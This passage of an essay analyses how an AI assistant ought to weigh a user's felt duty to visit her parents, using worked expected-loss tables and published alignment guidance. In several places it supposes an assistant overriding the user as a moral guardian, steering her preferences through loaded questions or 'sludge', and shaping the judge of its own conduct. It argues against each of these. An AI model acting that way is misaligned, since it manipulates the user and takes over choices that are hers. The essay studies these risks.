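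These reasons support different filters. Goodin's would remove Leila's guilt in version B, because she wishes it didn't move her. Harsanyi's ban on hostile preferences would keep it, because the guilt, if anything, makes her kinder to her parents. The ban would also exclude the pleasures of Wei Dai's sadist, even if the sadist fully endorsed them. So Goodin's reason supports premise 2, while Harsanyi's ban gives endorsement no special role.

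Filtering out a duty doesn't mean ignoring the pain that comes with it. Suppose a visit is worth 4 to Leila's parents and costs her 5 in time and effort, and staying at home would cause her guilt worth 3. The balance in favour of the visit is

4 + 3 − 5 = 2

The 3 belongs in the sum even if the rule is worthless, because feeling miserable all evening is bad for Leila. The conclusion that the duty should get "no weight" is therefore too strong if it means the assistant should disregard how she will feel on Sunday night. But if the 3 measures only the pain of guilt, the assistant can look for other ways to relieve it. If a kind word from her mother removed the guilt, the balance would be 4 − 5 = −1, and the walk would be the better plan. If the 3 stood for something she valued in going, a kind word wouldn't replace it.

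### Who may hold her to it

A learner that gave weight to duties people reject could become a moral guardian, deciding what Leila owed her parents and arranging her weekends so that she did it. Leila can argue with an aunt who holds the same view of family, or avoid her, but the assistant controls her calendar and may be pressing that view on millions of other people. It would also make mistakes. Lovett observes that outsiders are poor judges of whether someone's commitment is reflective, and are more likely to judge it reflective if they share it.

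This is a serious objection to enforcing duties, but not to recognizing them. Whether the duty is among a person's values, whether she really has it, and who may enforce it are separate questions.

| | Is it the person's value? | Is it a real duty? | Who may enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The father who wants to leave his three-year-old alone** | No | Yes | The other parent and, if necessary, the state |
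| **The office worker and his tie** | No | Hardly, if the rule is pointless | His employer, at work |
| **The woman who feels she can't leave her abusive partner** | No | No | Nobody |
| **Huck's duty to turn Jim in** | Yes, if endorsement is enough | No | Nobody, although the law did |
| **Leila's weekly visits, version B** | No | Perhaps a duty to visit, but probably not every week | Her parents may complain, but not compel her |

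Someone who argues for ignoring Leila's duty answers only the first question and treats the others as settled. Someone who worries that Leila's parents have a claim on her can make the opposite mistake and infer that, because her duty is real, her assistant should make sure she fulfills it. Lovett points out that the people in a queue have a special standing to resent someone who jumps it. Similarly, if Leila owes her parents a visit, they have a special standing to resent her for not visiting, which her assistant lacks.

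The father's case is different because his daughter would be in danger and can't speak for herself. An assistant that refuses to book his trip is declining to take part in harming her, and it doesn't need authority over how he lives in general to do that. If he also asked it to book a babysitter, the reason for refusing would disappear, even if he only wanted one to avoid trouble with the police.

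Nothing comparable is at stake if Leila misses a lunch. In version B, if she tells the assistant to accept the walk, it should. It could also suggest that she ring her mother before Saturday's shopping, since her parents have an interest in knowing how many people to cook for. If she asked it to tell them that she was ill, it could offer to help her write an honest message instead.

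## How a learner should treat a duty it cannot classify

If Leila tells her assistant to accept the walk, it can follow her instruction. But her friend may well propose the walk before she has said anything about the Sunday rule. The assistant then has to plan the day without knowing whether she endorses that duty. It could ignore the duty, weight it like any other preference, discount it, treat it as a constraint, count only the pain of her guilt, or ask her.

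### Six policies for one Sunday

Suppose the assistant knows how strong Leila's motives are, though it could not learn this from her calendar. Her affection counts 2 in favour of a visit and her felt duty counts 4, while the drive and the lost walk count 5 against it. If she misses the visit, guilt will spoil her evening, which counts 1 against missing it.

| Policy | Calculation | Plan |
|---|---|---|
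| **Ignore the duty** | 2 − 5 = −3 | Walk |
| **Weight it like any preference** | 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 | Visit |
| **Discount it by half** | 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 | Walk |
| **Treat it as a constraint** | None, since she goes whatever the total | Visit |
| **Count only the pain of guilt** | 2 + 1 − 5 = −2 | Walk |
| **Ask** | Depends on her answer | Visit in version A, walk in version B |

Policies other than asking use no information about endorsement, so each produces the same plan in versions A and B. That plan is a mistake in version A if it accepts the walk, and in version B if it insists on the visit.

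Leila either visits or doesn't, so discounting the duty can't produce a compromise on any one Sunday. With these numbers, a discount of less than 25% leaves the visit in place and a larger one removes it. Over many Sundays, some more tiring than others, a discount would reduce her visits in both versions, probably to too few for the Leila who is glad to go and too many for the one who resents the rule.

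Treating a duty as a constraint suits cases like the nurse's, but it would keep Leila's visit in the diary even if she had flu. Giving the duty a weight instead allows for exceptions. However, the weight depends only on how strongly she feels the duty, so the assistant would schedule more visits if her mother made her feel guiltier.

### Guilt as a cost

Counting only the pain of guilt may appeal to a developer who doesn't want to take sides about families, because the assistant can count a miserable evening without judging the family rule behind the guilt.

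In version A, however, this policy leaves out most of what matters to her. She visits because she thinks she should, and the guilt is only how she feels when she doesn't. If a good film took her mind off the guilt, the assistant would give even less weight to visiting, though what she cares about would not have changed.

The policy can also fail in version B if the assistant plans one Sunday at a time. Suppose that, guilt aside, a free Sunday is now worth 2 more to Leila than a visit. Guilt lowers the value of the first free Sunday by 3, and each later one brings a third less guilt than the one before.

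| Free Sunday | Gain | Guilt | Net | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **Second** | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Third** | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| **Fourth** | 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

By the fourth free Sunday she is better off than if she had kept visiting. But an assistant that looked only at the coming weekend would always rate the visit higher by 1, so she would never reach the second free Sunday. Each visit would spare her some guilt but preserve the conditions that produce it.

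But theories of the norm system disagree about whether the guilt would fade. If it stayed at 3, every free Sunday would leave her 1 worse off. She could find out by trying a few, but the assistant shouldn't run this experiment without her agreement.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking seems the obvious solution, but it interrupts her and may be unwelcome. A simple calculation shows when it is worth doing. Let p be the probability that Leila endorses the duty, and let the costs, on a new scale, be as follows:

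- Dropping a duty she endorses costs 10, because she loses time with her parents that she may not get back.
- Upholding a duty she doesn't endorse costs 4, because she loses a Sunday.
- Asking costs 1.
- Getting the plan right costs nothing.

Dropping the duty is a mistake only if she endorses it, which has probability p, so the expected loss is 10p. The expected loss from upholding it is 4(1 − p), because that is a mistake only if she doesn't endorse it. If her answer is always accurate, asking has a loss of 1 whatever p is.

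Asking is therefore better than dropping the duty when 10p is more than 1, so when p is above 0.1. It is better than upholding the duty when 4(1 − p) is more than 1, so when p is below 0.75. The assistant should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.75.

| p | Drop | Uphold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| **0.5** | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **0.9** | 9 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the assistant can't ask, perhaps because the friend needs a reply while Leila is on a plane, it should uphold the duty whenever 4(1 − p) is less than 10p, which means p is above 4/14, or about 0.29. So it should keep the visit even if it thinks she probably rejects the rule, as long as it is less than about 71% sure.

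Now suppose that her answer is wrong one time in five, and that p is 0.5. Half the time she endorses the duty, and a wrong answer leads the assistant to drop it, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. The other half of the time she doesn't, and a wrong answer leads it to uphold the duty, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4. With the cost of the question itself, the total is

1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4

Upholding the duty without asking leads to a loss of only 2, so asking is no longer worthwhile. The two policies do equally well when her answer is wrong one time in seven, or about 14%. Answers to repeated questions in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues suggest that people could easily be that unreliable.

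The direction of the errors also matters. Guilt is more likely to make Leila claim a duty she rejects than deny one she accepts. If she always answers correctly when she endorses the duty but says yes 40% of the time when she doesn't, one answer in five is still wrong. The total is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, and asking is worth it again. If she instead makes errors only by denying a duty she endorses, at the same 40% rate, perhaps because she wants to sound independent, the total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.

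The learner can also reuse one answer for many weekends. Over ten Sundays, the expected loss is 20 if it upholds the duty, 15 if it asks once and follows an answer that is wrong one time in five (1 + 10 × 1.4), and 24 if it asks every week. This favours asking early and rarely, although a wrong answer would then affect all ten Sundays.

The results depend heavily on the penalties assigned to the two errors, which somebody has to choose. If the penalty were 10 for upholding an unwanted duty and 4 for dropping an endorsed one, an assistant that couldn't ask would keep the visit only if p were above 0.71. Complaints would be a poor way to set these penalties, because they mostly reveal only one of the two errors.

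### Questions that change the answer

The calculation assumes that Leila has a view before the assistant asks, but the wording of the question can change that view. "Do you really want this?" suggests that she might not, and may make a duty she had never questioned start to look optional. "Would your parents be hurt if you didn't come?" pushes her the other way. An assistant could steer her in either direction without telling her anything false.

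*Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that measuring preferences can also change them. People's answers depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Leila in version C has never considered the rule, so she is the easiest to influence. If she says on a whim that of course she wants to go, she may come to want it more, and the assistant would record a commitment that its own question helped create.

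The assistant could ask a more neutral question: whether to keep holding Sundays for her parents, leave them free or check with her each time. That way it asks for an instruction without inviting her to doubt her motives. Her answer would reveal less about those motives, though, because in version B guilt might lead her to tell the assistant to hold the day.

Leila may have views about which influences on her preferences are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. Someone can welcome a change but object to how it came about. Leila might be happy to lose the Sunday rule after a long talk with her brother, but furious to learn that she had lost it because her assistant had spent a year making visits slightly harder to book. Franklin and colleagues mention that behavioural scientists call such tactics "sludge", which includes making an action slower or more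 complicated than necessary.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes asking for consent first. A system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences would check that she was comfortable with the change before showing her the recommendation. Film classification is a little like this, because it warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. An assistant could similarly tell Leila that talking about the visits might change how she feels about them, and ask whether she wants to talk about them.

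Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system required to respect people's preferences about their own preferences could try to change the preferences it was supposed to respect. The assistant might first persuade Leila that independent people question their families' rules, and then get her sincere consent to questioning this one.

They also classify tastes by whether a person likes having them. A guilty pleasure is something she likes but wishes she didn't. Disliking exercise and wishing one liked it is a "guilty hatred". These categories suit tastes in things like films and exercise better than they suit duties. In version B, guilt is the motive Leila wishes she didn't have, not a feeling she has about a taste. But they also observe that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, and Leila could similarly dislike her guilt and still not want an assistant to help her get rid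 of it.

### Whose approval, and when?

Another way to limit the assistant's influence is to require that Leila approve of the results later. *Constructive Alignment* expresses this as a constraint on an AI system's policy:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happens up to time T, including the system's actions and the changes in the person's beliefs and preferences. θ_T stands for her preferences at time T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back with those preferences, and is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The system may use a policy only if her dissatisfaction stays below the limit ε_refl.

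For Leila, the result could depend entirely on T. Suppose the assistant helps her switch to visiting every other week, and the limit is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| When she looks back | Her dissatisfaction | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| **The first Sunday evening at home** | 7 | No |
| **Six months later, when the guilt has faded** | 1 | Yes |
| **The week after her father's funeral** | 8 | No |

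*Constructive Alignment* calls the constraint "horizon-relative" and suggests that a designer could require approval over a period instead of on a single date. But the designer would still have to decide how much the week of the funeral should count. Grief might show Leila what her father meant to her, or it might make any missed Sunday seem unforgivable. Existing methods also have to favour some date, usually implicitly. According to research that *Constructive Alignment* summarizes, learning from demonstrations favours a person's early preferences, training on human feedback favours later judgements, and typical recommender systems favour immediate engagement.

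The assistant could also satisfy the constraint by influencing the person who will judge it. If it spent six months praising Leila's independence, she might look back with approval. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds a separate limit on how far her expected preferences under the system's policy can differ from those under a baseline policy. Suppose her support for the rule would stay at 5 out of 10 without the assistant but fall by half a point a month with it. The gap would be 2 after four months and 3 after six. A developer who capped the gap at 2 would have to prevent further drift after the fourth month. A second cap applies to the sum of the monthly gaps, which would reach 10.5 after six months.

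Nobody can observe what Leila would have thought without the assistant, so the baseline has to be an estimate. It isn't neutral either, because her mother would still ring every Friday. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's path already involves structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. Leila's Sundays are much less serious than that, but the cap would protect her from her assistant and not from her family. It could even stop the assistant from helping her drop a rule when she had asked it to, unless the baseline included the help a good friend would give.

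A third constraint is that the system must not act in ways that can be expected to make a person's factual errors worse, though it may correct those errors where the evidence is reliable. If Leila thinks her parents are alone when she misses a Sunday, and the assistant knows from her messages that they play cards with the neighbours, it can tell her. The constraint doesn't cover moral disagreement, so it doesn't allow the assistant to correct her view of what daughters owe their parents.

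### Asking and explaining

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an assistant would be safer if it never asked questions, even if questions can steer people. Brown's account of authenticity combines acting on desires that one endorses with understanding what those desires are. A recommender system can't tell from clicks and viewing times which desires a user endorses, so it has to ask.

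One of Brown's examples resembles Leila's case. A lawyer chose her career to please her parents, and goes to work every day although she doesn't endorse the desire that keeps her there. She wants to be a painter. Brown imagines that her frustration arose only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. The question partly created the desire to paint, and Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding.

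It probably is one in her case, since Brown stipulates that she regrets her career. But the same question could unsettle a lawyer who took up law to please her parents and grew to love the work. If someone wants something different after being asked, we can't tell from that alone whether the question helped her.

Brown also requires a system to explain its recommendations, and the example of Farah shows why. She grew up in a conservative Muslim family, now considers herself progressive, and notices that social media keeps showing her content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she still behaves like one, and limits contact with her relatives to overcome that part of herself. But the system was responding mainly to her neighbourhood, so that part of her may not exist.

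Leila could draw a similar conclusion from her own assistant. If every Friday it suggests a visit, she may infer that it has detected how devoted or trapped she is. The real reason might be that she went on eight of the last ten Sundays, or that people her age often visit their parents. Brown suggests stating the inference in the question, for instance by telling users that they often engage with content popular with a certain group and asking whether they want more. Leila's assistant could explain that it keeps Sundays free because she usually visits then, and ask whether it should continue. She could then correct the assumption without guessing what it was.

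The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who look to algorithms to learn about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that this applies only to people who defer to the algorithm. Someone can instead treat a recommendation as a reason to ask herself a question. This is a good reply as long as the assistant presents its guess as a guess. It is easier for Leila to question herself after a plain report of what she has done and said than after being told "You seem to feel trapped by these visits."

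Asking has a practical limit too, because many people ignore the controls that platforms already offer. Brown hopes that conversational systems will do better. Leila might well answer a question in passing, even if she would never look for the same option in a settings menu.

### Keeping options open

Until the assistant knows more, it can try not to settle the matter for her. Following Wei Dai's advice to avoid anything that could turn out to be very bad often means keeping options open. *Constructive Alignment* similarly proposes that the less confident an AI system is about a person's preferences, the more it should favour plans that preserve her ability to shape her own future, including her ability to change her mind.

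A wrong choice about one Sunday is unlikely to be very bad for Leila. Missing most of her father's last years would be, and spending a decade of Sundays following a rule she rejects might be too. A mistake about this weekend is therefore less serious than a mistake about a standing arrangement. The assistant could tentatively schedule the visit and ask the friend whether Saturday would work, without booking recurring visits or routinely turning down walks.

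This policy can be used to justify doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* describes an earlier proposal that a system should act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction always passes this test, so the system would often do nothing. For Leila, that would mean going on as before, which is the wrong result in version B. Keeping options open also causes problems for other people, because her parents need to know whether to cook and her friend may stop asking.

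### What developers ask of their models

In version B, Leila has told the assistant that she wishes she didn't feel bound to visit every week. Now suppose that on Friday she tells it to book Sunday's visit anyway.

OpenAI addressed this tension when it updated its Model Spec in October 2026. Within OpenAI's safety boundaries, its models should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. The assistant therefore has both an instruction to book the visit and a remembered complaint about the rule.

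According to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can help her reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines her agency. Mowshowitz writes that it should also check with her when it expects that she might not endorse a request on reflection.

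The assistant should therefore book Leila's visit. Her instruction is excellent evidence of what she wants it to do this weekend, though poor evidence of whether she endorses the rule. Even if the assistant correctly predicted that she would one day give up weekly visits, it shouldn't cancel this one. Whether it should check with her first is less clear. In OpenAI's example, someone might regret sending an angry email, so a short pause is plainly useful. Leila may not regret seeing her parents on Sunday but still resent having felt that she must. Her case is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

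The guidance on memory may also conflict with Brown's advice. Mowshowitz reports that models should use memories silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for Leila's favourite route. But she may have complained only because she was tired that day, and if the assistant silently used her complaint to suggest fewer visits, she couldn't correct it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models starts instead from the user's reliance on Claude, which it accepts if the user would endorse it on reflection. This standard applies to how Leila uses the assistant, not to the duty itself. She might gladly rely on it for traffic reports but not want it to book visits so smoothly that she never thinks about whether to go. The assistant should therefore still book Sunday as she asked, but it might suggest confirming each visit instead of setting up a recurring one. Mowshowitz sees a broader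 contrast between the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue and OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules, though both lead to the same booking in this case.

These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so developers would need to test what an assistant actually does with someone like Leila.

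The assistant could reasonably book the visit, remind her in a sentence that she had mentioned wanting to feel less bound by the weekly rule, and offer to look at other arrangements whenever she likes. The booking doesn't have to wait for her answer, and she can see what the assistant has remembered. If she ignores the offer, the assistant should not repeat it every Friday, because that would pressure her to give up the visits.
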